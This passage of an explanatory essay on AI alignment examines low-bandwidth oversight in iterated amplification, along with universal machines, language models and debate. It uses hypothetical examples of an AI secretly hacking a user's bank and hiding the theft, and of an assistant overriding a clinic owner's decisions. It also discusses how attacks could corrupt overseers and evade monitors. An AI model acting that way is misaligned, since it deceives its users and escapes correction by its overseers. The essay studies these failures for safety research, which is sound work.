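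All the errors were of one kind, and anyone who thought to try a list of identical values would have had a good chance of finding one. This supports Christiano's assumption that deliberate search beats random sampling. But a search that finds no errors is weaker evidence than a complete check, because the searchers may not have thought of the right inputs.

### Using AI to do the checking

A person working at 30 seconds a list would have needed 1.4 years to mark those 335,922 lists. A computer could mark them all because a few lines of code can count symbols and identify the right answers. No such code exists for deciding whether an overseer is still honest and helpful.

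A language model might make that judgement. A thousand copies, each judging one query a second, would get through 10⁸ queries in 28 hours and 10¹² in 32 years. Far more computing power might raise the limit by another ten or twenty bits, but not close to 100 bits, which is about 10³⁰ queries. Even at a billion queries a second, judging that many would take about 32 trillion years.

People would then read only the queries that the model flagged. If it flagged one in 10,000, they would have 10,000 queries to read, which is about two weeks' work for one person. They would also need to estimate how many attacks the model had missed, which they could do by rechecking a random sample of the queries it passed. This guarantee would again be statistical, even though the model had checked every query. If they rechecked 300,000 and found no attacks, then by the 3/n rule up to one in 100,000 of the passed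 queries could still be attacks, or about 1,000 in the whole list.

Checking each query once may not be enough if the overseer is a model that stands in for a person. Language models usually pick each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same query can get different answers. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, examined a small model that plans how to manufacture a part and has only 7,840 possible inputs, or 13 bits. One version planned every part in its test set correctly when it always took the most likely next step. It still gave more than 9% of its probability to other plans, which would eventually appear if it sampled its answers. Some of those plans could be good, but testing only the most likely answer doesn't show whether they are.

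Spieker and colleagues handle this by following the likely continuations of an answer and adding up the probability of those that meet a requirement. They count any branch they cut off as unknown, which gives guaranteed lower and upper limits on the total. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a related method that narrows such limits step by step for a single prompt. Either method would have to run again for each of the 10⁸ queries, and both need a rule for which answers are acceptable. It would be simpler to record one answer to each query, vet it, and reuse it instead of running the model again.

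Checking the queries would take much less work if people didn't have to go through them one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs, and must never approve a faulty system, needs in the worst case a number of tests proportional to the number of possible inputs. Faster methods depend on some structure in the inputs. In the digit-by-digit procedure, for example, 100 of the 131 queries show two digits, and one rule for comparing digits covers all 100. If most of a 60-bit query space followed rules like that, people could check the rules and prove that the overseer's answers obey them. This would work for a lookup table or for a model with readable code, like the ones Lee and colleagues trained, but not for a human, whose reasoning nobody can inspect in that way.

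AI might also help to write the table. A commenter on Saunders's post suggested building a system with high-bandwidth overseers and asking it to design the core for a low-bandwidth one, in case humans aren't clever enough to do it themselves. Another asked what would happen if an attack had already corrupted the first system, which might then produce a table containing the attack and corrupt the people who checked it. The reply was that risk grows with size. In its illustrative numbers, a group of 10²⁰ overseers might almost certainly fail where a group of 10¹⁵ would not, and the smaller group might be enough for the job. Letting the AI fill in answers but not choose the queries would give partial protection. If a simple program lists every query in order, a corrupted system has fewer ways to show a checker harmful text, though it could still try through the answers.

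### Vetted answers in an unsafe group

Even if the vetting works and every entry in the table is honest and helpful, Christiano sees two ways the group as a whole could fail to be corrigible.

The first is selection, in which a large group keeps the ideas and working habits that seem to help and drops the rest. Over time this could favour patterns that are good at getting the group to keep them, and some of those might come to pursue goals that no member of the group has. Christiano thinks this is probably solvable, because the techniques that protect individual overseers from lapses and attacks can also be applied to groups. But he found the problem confusing and thought the tools for analysing it were missing.

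The second is the pair of questions already mentioned, "What does the user want?" and "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Saunders presents them as a way of splitting "What action does the user want me to take?" The split can fail when the answer to the first question leaves out something the user values. In an invented case, the owner of a small clinic asks for help running it. The first overseers describe her values as short waiting times and low costs. She also wants to decide for herself which patients to turn away, but they leave this out because she has never needed to say it. The next overseers look for the plan that does best by this description. Turning patients away without telling her does very well, and slightly better than asking her first, because asking takes time.

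Every answer in this chain would pass a check. The first overseers described the owner's values as honestly as they could, and the others correctly worked out what followed from that description. But the owner lost her chance to object, which was not part of any single query. Small queries make this loss harder to notice. An overseer who reads the whole plan might wonder whether the owner has agreed to it, while one who sees only "What is best according to [1]?" can't tell how tentative the description behind [1] is.

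People could not check every combination of answers. A table of 10⁸ entries has about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, which would take about 21 billion person-years to check at 30 seconds each, and a harmful combination could involve many more than two answers. People who already know that a particular pair is dangerous can change the table so that the second question leads to a proposal for the user to approve. But they won't learn which combinations to look for by going through the entries one at a time.

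Christiano accepts this. He says that being sensible is not enough, and that the human has to understand what kinds of optimisation make a group incorrigible. A sufficiently paranoid person might manage it with existing knowledge, but he expected it to go well mainly because he expected better theory. Saunders adds that "corrigible" is still defined too imprecisely for anyone to judge whether a given way of splitting a task is corrigible. He also thinks the problem is worse for low-bandwidth overseers, because people have to solve it beforehand, while high-bandwidth overseers could perhaps work out some of the answer while the system is running.

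One reader of Saunders's post asked what the overseers could maximise instead of the user's values. A commenter suggested hard constraints. In the commenter's example, a system chooses two numbers, and a separate step adjusts them whenever their sum reaches 3. Such a limit holds whatever the system's goal is, and people can check it without understanding the rest of the system. However, a rule like "don't take decisions away from the user" is much harder to write as an inequality.

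## Tasks that seem to need more than small queries

Someone who grew up speaking French and English can translate most sentences between them in seconds but can't say how. They learned from a huge number of examples, and they can use the skill only by reading a sentence and noticing what it means. Wei Dai raised translation as a problem for Christiano's proposal. Christiano accepted that a person who can use a skill but can't examine how it works cannot split it into parts.

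The French sentence "Il a posé un lapin à sa sœur" means that he stood his sister up, though the literal translation is "He put down a rabbit for his sister". A fluent reader sees the meaning at once. But a query space of 10⁸ has room for only two arbitrary words at a time, and someone shown just "posé un" or "un lapin" has no hint that the rabbit is figurative.

Christiano would split such tasks anyway. When a user wants the French sentence [x] in English, the group has to answer without any translator seeing all of [x], so the translation gets worse. After enough rounds of amplification, the system may have no knowledge of French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. The impoverished overseer, limited to the billion most common queries, is all that remains of the original human.

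How much this matters depends on how capable the system has to be. As Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Christiano claims only that his approach would produce a system as capable as some known, unaligned machine learning algorithm, not that it could directly solve every problem a human can. By this standard, the system doesn't need a native speaker's feel for French, but it must translate at least as well as an ordinary translation program.

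A group can lose efficiency or judgement about values as well as ability. It might still manage a task but need far more computation than a rival, or it might do the task competently without noticing that the user would object to the result.

### Learning the skill again from outside

Christiano replies that the system can recover its lost ability in French from dictionaries, translated texts and human translators. It would store what it learns, and this stored state could be as expressive as anything the system might have learned by ordinary training. The system would use pointers to refer to the stored state, so no overseer would have to read much of it. For the rabbit sentence, agents could search a list of idioms a few letters at a time until they found "poser un lapin".

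Wei Dai made two objections in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* One was that the individual agents would by then do little beyond carrying out literal instructions, so he couldn't see the advantage over training a model directly on the same sources. The other was that outside experts, being human, are also vulnerable to attack. A translator who is shown long passages may read one that contains an attack, and whatever the system learns from that person afterwards may be corrupt. But a translator who is shown only fragments can't use the skill that the system is trying to learn.

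Christiano had claimed only to separate the risks of outside knowledge from the training of the agent. This separation has some value because a corrupted translator damages the system's French, which people could discard and replace, while a corrupted overseer affects everything the system does.

### Translating in small pieces

Christiano also thought that a group could translate by explicit analysis. In the same discussion, he divided the task into two stages, first turning the source text into a representation of its meaning, then expressing that meaning in the target language. In the first stage, agents would ask whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom, whether a grammar rule could produce it, which sentences in a database contain similar constructions, and whether a proposed meaning fits those sentences.

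Wei Dai asked him to try this on a sentence with a subtle ambiguity. It begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still" and adds that a few seconds at a time was their limit. Christiano's procedure has three steps:

1. Split the sentence in two at every possible point.
2. For each split, ask other agents for the most plausible meanings of each part. They can split the parts again.
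3. Pair every meaning of the first part with every meaning of the second, and ask what each combination would mean and how plausible it is.

Splitting after "class" gives a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and leads to the ordinary reading. The other reading is that the undisciplined children tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano wasn't sure the group could find this reading without searching either a very large database or nearby meanings that a writer might have confused with the literal one.

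He described working through the whole tree as exponentially slow. For a sentence of 20 words, analysing both parts of every split from scratch takes 3¹⁹ phrase analyses, or about 1.2 billion. But the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, so a program that reused its results for repeated phrases would need only 210 analyses. Judging which meanings are plausible would still be necessary.

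The queries in this sketch are also larger than they look. One of Christiano's examples is a request for a plausible meaning of the six-word phrase "something you design for the present", and a participant suggested grammatical phrases of up to ten words. At 6.7 bits a word, the figure from Ren and colleagues' guessing experiment, ten words carry 67 bits. That corresponds to about 10²⁰ distinct queries, more than a trillion times the 10⁸ that Christiano considered probably safe.

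An overseer can still contribute some knowledge under a much tighter limit. Saunders suggested showing an overseer a single word w in an otherwise hidden sentence, "[s1] w [s2]". The overseer lists the meanings of w, and other agents test each one against the rest of the sentence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, this adds only about 17 bits. Wei Dai found the example unsatisfying, because dictionaries already exist and would be cheap to produce if they didn't.

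He also asked how such a system would learn from its mistakes. Suppose a customer sends back a bad translation. A neural network can learn from the correction by adjusting each connection according to how much that connection contributed to the error. The overseers' answers are fixed, so Saunders proposed keeping the group's background knowledge in a separate record and updating that. To find the faulty entry, agents would trace the wrong word back through the agents that produced it.

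Wei Dai replied with a case where this seems to fail. Two large subtrees estimate how likely each of two meanings is, and the group picks the wrong meaning. The error could be anywhere in either subtree. A programmer would check whether the intermediate results seemed sensible, but that again takes intuition about the language that overseers can't apply to fragments.

### Settling a dispute about a picture with one pixel

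Vision resembles translation, since people recognise a cat without knowing how. Christiano still believed a low-bandwidth group could classify images. His evidence was a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving's thinking about debate, which he had played three times. Saunders reproduces his description in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*.

Two debaters argue before a judge about what an image shows. One claims that it shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears. The debater defends this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. He thought this strongly suggested that amplification could classify images, because a group could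 follow the same tree of claims in reverse, from the pixels up to "cat".

The judge in this game doesn't need to recognise a cat, and one pixel in 16 shades of grey carries only 4 bits. But the judge also hears the claims and has to decide whether each one follows from the simpler claims beneath it. For example, pointy ears don't prove that the animal is a cat, because foxes have them too. To keep the query space small, the claims would have to come from a short list or stay mostly behind pointers.

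The claim includes the word "approximately", so one pixel on the wrong side of a line doesn't refute it. The debaters could agree that up to 5% of the pixels near the edge may be on the wrong side, then argue about the count. They could narrow that argument to half of the edge, then a quarter, and so on down to one pixel. This works, but somebody has to choose the 5% and find a similar definition for "pointy".

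Following the tree in reverse is harder than winning the debate. Suppose the image has 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and each exchange narrows the disputed area to a quarter of its previous size. Ten exchanges are then enough to reach one pixel. The debaters know which quarter to choose because they have seen the whole picture. A group of low-bandwidth overseers has nobody who has seen it, so the group may have to examine all of the million or so pixels and search for the claims that a debater would simply have made. Three informal games suggest that a short argument exists for someone who already knows the answer. They don't test whether the group could find it. (Later experiments measured how accurate judges are when they see only a few pixels.)

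It's also unclear how far the idea extends to translation. A judge can locate an edge from an image's pixels, but can't tell what French speakers mean by the rabbit sentence from its individual letters. Settling a dispute about meaning would depend on how people use the phrase, so the judge would need a record of usage that both debaters accepted.

### Judgement about what people want

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai was mainly concerned with helpfulness. He argued that people's sense of how to help someone while leaving that person in control may be as inaccessible as a translator's skill. When he tries to be helpful, he builds a model of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general. He uses this model to interpret the request, then looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control.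 Much of this depends on knowledge and judgement he can't inspect. Overseers without that knowledge and judgement would take requests too literally, and often wouldn't realise that a sentence could have another meaning.

In his example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know that the user considers this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence, probably easy to avoid and not severe enough to prevent later correction. He would call the AI incorrigible if it had kept the theft secret *because* the user would otherwise have corrected it. Saunders thought the AI's intentions were at fault, because it had optimised too hard for its rough model of the user's morals. Researchers could train overseers to avoid this mistake without teaching them every user's morals.

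Christiano agreed that a small core for reasoning couldn't reliably detect ambiguities and errors, and he wasn't optimistic about finding a core that was already good at modelling users. He hoped instead for one that would improve at such tasks as it was amplified, without working against the user in the meantime. He called Wei Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection, and Wei Dai later added a note that they had been using "corrigibility" in slightly different senses.

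They still disagreed about how often a well-meaning system would make a disastrous mistake. Another participant, zhukeepa, expected such mistakes by default. On this view, an assistant is safe only if it can recognise almost every action its user would consider high-impact, so that it knows when to ask first. That ability may depend on tacit knowledge, such as a founder's sense of who could take over the company.

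Christiano expected disastrous mistakes of this kind to be rare. He argued that an AI doesn't need much philosophical skill to notice that a binding agreement covering all its future behaviour is a big deal. Simple considerations, such as whether an action is irreversible and how many resources it uses, would usually be enough. "Can anyone undo [1]?" is a small query, though answering it may take a large tree. Such questions could still miss an action that looks minor but damages something only this user cares about.

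Careful wording can restore some of the lost judgement. Christiano would have an overseer ask what to do given that [1] is the best guess about the user's values, rather than what behaviour is best according to values [1]. The overseer can then see that the description might be wrong and that the user might be worth asking. If every query came in both a "final" and a "best guess" version, the query space would grow by only one bit. Christiano thought a group could probably carry this caution through all its reasoning, though this would make the tree larger, but he wasn't sure.

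### People have to make their reasoning explicit

Saunders concludes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that in a low-bandwidth system, people first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI then learns the explicit version instead of learning to reason from humans. This removes one of the main reasons for optimism about iterated amplification, that a group of people thinking in their usual way would bring common sense about human motives and reach solutions other people could understand. Saunders warns readers not to count that benefit in the method's favour while also relying on Christiano's confidence in the method, because Christiano considered the low-bandwidth version most likely to work.

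On philosophical questions, a system with high-bandwidth overseers could summarise a difficult decision and give it to a highly competent person, who might choose well without having a theory of rational decision. With a lookup table, there is no such person to ask, so researchers would have to specify in advance a procedure for finding the right theory, including criteria for a good one, a set of candidates, and a starting probability for each candidate. The procedure could be far too slow to run directly, and Saunders allows that it might be easier to specify than the theory itself. Still, thinking this through made him more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work.

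In a related discussion, a critic asked whether using lookup tables means researchers must again notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system. The reply was that it does, to some extent. A human following a manual can understand a question with a typo, which a lookup table might not handle, but a human who sees only small queries has little to notice.

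### Keeping up with less restricted systems

A group that could eventually do everything might still be too slow to be useful. Christiano argued in the discussion of Wei Dai's post that amplification can turn even an exponentially slow algorithm into a competitive one, because the finished system is a model that imitates the tree.

Wei Dai pointed out that the model has to be able to learn every intermediate skill. Christiano's approach to translation relies on linguistics. In 2018 machine learning could already produce translations, but as far as Wei Dai knew it couldn't learn to apply linguistics well enough to reproduce that ability. A rival model trained directly on pairs of sentences wouldn't need to learn to apply linguistics. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on iterated amplification. Language models have since become much better at explaining grammar, so linguistics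 may no longer be a good example, but the objection applies to any skill that a model can learn more easily than the reasoning behind it.

In another exchange with Wei Dai, a researcher, almost certainly Evan Hubinger, doubted that a low-bandwidth overseer could be competitive at all, though he thought it would be nice if it worked. Wei Dai mentions the researcher's post on "mechanistic corrigibility", which matches *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, published on 22 August 2019 under Hubinger's username, evhub. The exchange therefore took place on or after that day.

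Hubinger didn't explain this doubt in detail, but his description of the training method suggests one reason. The model's competitiveness depends mostly on how capable the amplified group is, and then on how much extra work the safety checks add. If small queries limit the group, they limit the model too. Wei Dai asked whether anyone had written up the case against low-bandwidth oversight and whether Christiano agreed with it. As far as Dai knew, Christiano was still evenly split between the two kinds of overseer.

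*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) introduced a distinction between training competitiveness, roughly whether a system is affordable to train, and performance competitiveness, roughly whether it does well enough once trained. Relying on small queries could hurt either. Huge trees of calls make training answers expensive to produce, and the finished model may lack a skill that nobody can split into parts, however much anyone spends.

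### Filtering what reaches the overseer

Hubinger instead suggested handling strange, manipulative inputs with something like "filtered HCH". HCH is the idealised tree of humans consulting copies of themselves. He gave no details in the exchange, but the general idea of filtering is to let the humans read ordinary text while screening out dangerous queries before they arrive. A translator could then see the whole rabbit sentence. The filter would have to cover messages between copies as well as the user's original request, since a corrupted copy can pass an attack on.

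Filtering hardly reduces the size of the query space. At 6.7 bits a word, a 100-word paragraph carries about 670 bits. A filter that rejected 999 out of every 1,000 possible paragraphs would remove only 10 of those bits, leaving far too many paragraphs to vet individually. Safety would then depend on how often the filter let an attack through, which people could estimate only by sampling. The filter would also need protection, because anything that reads a whole query to judge it is exposed to whatever the query contains. A group of low-bandwidth overseers might be able to screen the queries, and it could be less capable than a group that had to carry out the tasks.

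Wei Dai asked Hubinger about a similar difficulty in a related proposal, in which an amplified earlier version of a model inspects the current version for signs of attack. He wanted to know how anyone could be sure the inspection would catch every kind of attack without raising so many false alarms that the system became uncompetitive. He didn't think ruling out one class of attacks at a time would help much. Hubinger agreed that a strong argument would have to cover every class, and said the question was still very open. He hoped the inspector could approve only models that it could verify were being transparent to it, so that it would reject unfamiliar kinds of attack without having to recognise them.

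## Proofs that a tiny set of rules can compute anything

Thirty distinct queries are enough to carry out any computation, given enough calls and memory, so translation must be hard for a low-bandwidth group for some reason other than a shortage of computing power. This result comes from the study of universal Turing machines, which is decades older than the idea of supervising AI with small queries.

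### A universal machine with 15 states

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape, which is an endless row of cells with one symbol in each, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its state is its only memory apart from the tape. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write in the cell, the direction to move the head, and the state to enter next. The machine keeps applying these rules until it reaches a combination that makes it stop.

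Most Turing machines do a single job, such as adding two numbers. A universal machine can do the job of any other Turing machine if someone first writes a description of that machine on its tape. Its rules stay the same, just as a processor's circuits do when it runs a different program. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out every step-by-step procedure that any computer can.

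Ought points out that overseers could run a universal machine one step at a time. Each copy of the overseer would need only the machine's state and the symbol in the current cell. The rest of the tape would stay behind pointers, with each cell pointing to its left and right neighbours.

The query space then contains one query for each combination of state and symbol. In 1956 Shannon asked how small a universal machine could be, and researchers have been finding smaller ones since. *Four Small Universal Turing Machines* (Neary and Woods, 2009) presents one with 15 states and 2 symbols, b and c. Of its 30 combinations, 29 have a rule and one stops the machine. Identifying one of 30 queries takes 4.9 bits, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each could check every answer in 15 minutes.

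In one of their worked examples, the head starts over a c, with another c and a b to its right. The first three overseers would meet these queries (bold marks the position of the head):

| The three cells | What the overseer sees | What the overseer answers |
|---|---|---|
| **c** c b | State 1, symbol c | Write c, move right, go to state 2 |
| c **c** b | State 2, symbol c | Write b, move right, go to state 3 |
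| c b **b** | State 3, symbol b | Write c, move left, go to state 5 |

The cells now hold c, b and c, and the fourth overseer sees "State 5, symbol b".

These steps are part of a count. The tape holds a list of instructions, and each item of data is a row of marks whose length determines which instruction the machine uses. The machine ticks off one mark in the data, moves left to tick off one entry in the list, and returns for the next mark. The three steps in the table tick off the first mark. The item in this example has only three marks, but ticking them all off takes 59 steps, and the machine then has to copy out the instruction. An overseer who sees "State 2, symbol c" can't tell that the machine is counting.

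The figure of 30 assumes an ordinary program fetches each symbol. If the overseers fetched the symbols themselves under meta-execution, they could keep the tape as two chains, one running left from the head and the other right. An overseer would then be in one of 15 states, with the head arriving from the left or the right. The next cell could be unopened, show b, show c, or lie beyond the end of the stored tape, which makes 120 views. Overseers who have passed the job on and are waiting to return an unopened reply add at most 90 more, so the total is at most 210 views, or 7.7 bits, which is still tiny.

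### How small and how slow

The 15-state machine is slow. A computation that takes t steps on an ordinary one-tape Turing machine can take on the order of t⁶ steps on this one. It imitates the ordinary machine indirectly, through a string-rewriting system that may need about t³ steps, and imitating that system squares the number. Ignoring constant factors, a 1,000-step computation could take 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at a billion steps a second.

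Most of this slowdown is avoidable. For decades the smallest universal machines seemed exponentially slow, because the standard construction stored the tape's contents as a tally, which is enormous for a long string. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, review their proof that these machines can run in polynomial time (a fixed power of t). They see little evidence that a smaller machine has to be exponentially slower. They also describe slightly larger machines that need only about t² steps. One has 8 states and 4 symbols, so an overseer running it would face at most 32 queries. That is two more than for the 15-state machine, but the 1,000-step computation would take about a million steps instead of 10¹⁸.

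The machine with the fewest combinations of state and symbol in the 2009 paper has 24, from 6 states and 4 symbols. Mathematicians have ruled out universal machines of the standard kind with only one state, only one symbol, or 2 symbols and up to 3 states. An unpublished result also rules out 2 states with 3 symbols. If that result is right, the minimum is between 8 and 24 combinations, or between 3 and 4.6 bits.

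Other kinds of machine already reach 3 bits. Rule 110 is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once. A cell's next value depends on its own value and its two neighbours' values, so there are only eight cases, and a person could memorise the answers to all of them. For example, a cell holding 1 between two 1s becomes 0, while a cell holding 1 between a 1 and a 0 stays at 1. Rule 110 is universal, provided that the row starts with suitable patterns repeating endlessly on both sides of the input.

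### Language models that follow the rules

A language model can take the overseer's place. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) asked whether a model could carry out any computation without outside help. Schuurmans had earlier given a model an external memory, but that setup also needed ordinary code to pass information between the model and the memory, and this code did some of the computing.

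A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Normally it writes the next token directly after the text in the window. Schuurmans and colleagues instead start the window at the beginning of a long string, add the model's output to the end of the whole string, and then move the window forward by one symbol. The model eventually reads its own earlier output, so the string serves as a memory of unlimited length.

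This procedure is a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. It has a list of rules, each matching the first few symbols of a string. At each step, it finds the matching rule, adds that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. For example, if the rule is that "ab" produces "c", the string "abba" becomes "abbac" and then "bbac".

Any model that always gives the same output for the same window behaves like some Lag system. One can list the output for every possible window and treat each entry as a rule, as with Saunders's lookup table.

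Schuurmans and colleagues then turned the 15-state machine into a Lag system with a window of only two symbols. Each symbol has three parts: the content of a tape cell, the machine's state if the head is there, and a marker that helps move the head. Most of the time the system just copies the first symbol to the end, so the string rotates.

Moving the head right takes far more steps than moving it left. A rule sees two neighbouring symbols and replaces only the first, so information can pass only from a symbol to its left-hand neighbour. To move the head one place to the right, the system has to send signals leftward around the string. A fast signal circles repeatedly, and a slow one advances one place on each circuit. When the slow signal reaches the cell to the right of the head, that cell becomes the head's new position. In a string of n symbols, a left move takes 2n steps and a right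 move takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, that is 200 steps to the left and 980,400 to the right.

The finished system has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, so its query space is 11.0 bits. Of these rules, 2,011 output one symbol and 16 output two. Only those 16 can make the string longer. Without them, the system could never use more memory than it started with, so it would not be universal.

To show that a real model could follow these rules, Schuurmans and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt containing the full list. They wrote each symbol as two tokens and removed randomness from the model's output. After some experimentation, they found a single prompt that worked. They then appended each of the 2,027 possible windows to that prompt, and the model produced the right output every time. Each input was long because it included all the rules, but there were only 2,027 different inputs.

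This is exhaustive vetting of a language model, but of a very undemanding kind, because the model had the correct answers in its prompt and a simple program could mark its responses. The check covered only the windows for which the system has a rule. The 262 symbols can form 68,644 pairs, and 97% of these went untested. None of the untested pairs should come up if the string starts in the proper form and every answer is correct. But a hardware fault or tampering could give the model an untested pair, and its answer could lead to more of them.

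Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, repeated the test with a smaller Lag system of 1,857 rules (10.9 bits) and 249 symbols. They used Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download. An automated search started with a description of the task and repeatedly revised the prompt based on the rules the model had got wrong. With the final prompt, the model applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

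They had already obtained this result with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its maker had since retired that model, so nobody else could check their work. The same problem would affect an AI overseer. Vetting a model's answers covers only that version of the model, with that prompt and those settings, so people would have to vet the answers again after an update.

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained networks, with internal numbers set at random and left fixed. They trained two small helper networks, one to turn each symbol into an input for the random network and another to turn its output back into a symbol. The helpers translated symbols one at a time, so the random network had to combine the two symbols in the window. They tested three types of network, with 30 random starting points for each. Once the networks were large enough, training found a code in every run that produced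 the right result for all 1,857 rules.

Training therefore doesn't give a language model its ability to compute anything. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that training makes the model more programmable, meaning people can more easily find an input that produces the behaviour they want. A random network needs a specially trained code, while a trained model can follow instructions in English. If even a random network can be universal, universality is very weak evidence that an overseer is competent, let alone helpful.

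### Why universality doesn't settle coverage

These proofs show that copies of a lookup table with as few as eight entries can do complicated things. But the proofs assume that somebody has already written a suitable program on the tape, and writing that program is most of the difficulty.

Suppose a group running the 15-state machine has to translate the French sentence about the rabbit. Its overseers know how to respond to "State 2, symbol c", and they would respond the same way if the task were to add two numbers. All the knowledge of French has to be on the tape, along with a program for using it. The overseers can't write this program, because none of their 30 queries involves translation.

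A short program could search for a translation by trying every possible English sentence, but recognising a good translation again takes knowledge of both languages. The program could instead learn from translated texts, but the group would then be running ordinary machine learning very slowly, with all its usual risks.

Christiano's core for reasoning is much more ambitious. His group starts with a question and no program, so the overseers' answers have to supply the method, including how to decide what to look up, which explanations to consider and when to ask the user. A universal machine can carry out all of these, as can any laptop, but somebody has to work them out in detail first.

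The number of steps may also be prohibitive, even though it grows only as a power of t. A program of a billion steps is a small job for a modern computer, but a machine that needs t² steps would take about 10¹⁸, or 32 years at the speed assumed above. The Lag system adds more calls. On a string of 1,000 symbols, it needs almost a billion to move the head one place to the right. Pointers avoid these extra calls, because an overseer who has one can go straight to the neighbouring cell. For this machine, they also reduce the query space.

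A more serious problem for safety is that a harmful program runs on the same rules as a harmless one. Two programs might both sort a charity's list of donors, but one also hides a copy of the donors' bank details in the sorted list. Overseers running either program would see the same 30 combinations of state and symbol and give the same correct answers. Someone could check all 30 without learning which program was on the tape. This is an extreme case of Christiano's worry that a group can be incorrigible even when each member behaves well.

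People could inspect the tape before running it, but Turing proved that no general procedure can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Mathematicians show that some very small machines are not universal by finding such a procedure for them. If a query space can run any program, no general method can check all of those programs. Even a fixed number of steps can be hard to predict. Neary and Woods explain that there is no very fast way to predict t steps of Rule 110, even with a great many processors working together, unless a widely held belief about parallel computing is false. People can still prove that particular programs are safe, or refuse to run any program without such a proof, but the system's safety then depends on that check and not on vetting the eight or thirty answers.

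Ought suggests a "reflect" command to catch failures that nobody notices because nobody sees the whole computation. The command gives an overseer a pointer to a record of the computation. Other overseers could then examine this record, for instance to find out whether the group had searched through more than a million possibilities, but they too would see only small pieces of it. Ought points out that a group able to understand large computations this way could use that ability to fix its own problems, but may need to fix them before it can gain the ability.

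The record would also be of little use if it contained only states and symbols. Ought suggests that a group could also become universal by running programs in Scheme, a programming language. An overseer might then see "if [1] is true, return [2]; otherwise return [3]", which is easier to understand than "State 2, symbol c". If they could see what [1] was for, they might notice that the two branches were swapped. But with everything behind pointers, they can only follow the instruction.

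A bigger query space doesn't necessarily give the overseer more to understand. The procedure for finding the smallest number in a list has 131 queries, and a person comparing two digits knows what "larger" means and would see that something was wrong if a letter appeared. The larger Lag system has 2,027 queries, but the overseer would have to look up the answer to each one and would have no opinion about it. They really would be the "human transistor" of the earlier objection, and replacing them with a program would lose nothing.

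The minimum for universal computation is therefore a poor guide to how small a useful query space could be. Each query must still mean something to the person answering it, so that their answer draws on knowledge the designers didn't have to write down. Saunders's one-word queries for translation meet this requirement to some extent. Limiting them to the 1,000 most common words would cut them from 17 bits to 10, but at either size the person contributes only what they know about single words.

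## Proofs about how little a debate judge must read

A low-bandwidth group has to search for the relevant parts of a task because none of its members has seen the whole task. In debate, AI systems that have seen the whole task do that search. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train such systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each debater for exposing the other's mistakes.

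In one example debate about where to go on holiday, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would branch into many arguments and counterarguments, but the debate follows just one branch, so the judge hears nothing about the beaches or the weather. Following one branch works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

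Counting prime numbers shows how one branch can settle a large question. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 169, with 95 in the first half of the range and 74 in the second. The judge checks that 95 and 74 add up to 169, and Bob says the count for the second half is wrong. Alice then has to split that half the same way. After about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a range up to a 100-digit number, the debate would take about 333 rounds, though nobody could count those primes one by one.

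Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (at most a fixed power of the question's length), however long it takes. But the judge in that proof may have to read the entire debate.

### Twenty-three bits for a million gates

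In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge really needs to read. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits with which a judge can always decide correctly. The bits can come from the input or from what the debaters wrote, and the judge can choose each one in light of the earlier ones. The debaters may write as much as they like. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues call each bit read a "query", which is much less than an overseer's query.)

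Their main tool is a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. Gates feed into later gates, and the last gate gives the answer. Alice argues that the answer is 0 and Bob that it is 1:

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob names one gate. It can be a gate whose written value doesn't follow from its inputs, or the last gate if Alice wrote 1 for it.
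3. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's value for that gate, and the gate's two inputs.
4. If the value is wrong, or if the last gate has the value 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

Take a course that a student can pass by passing either both written exams or both oral exams. Gate 1 combines the written exams with AND, gate 2 does the same for the oral exams, and gate 3 combines the two results with OR. A student has passed both written exams and failed one oral, so the true values are 1, 0 and 1. Alice has to argue that the student failed the course:

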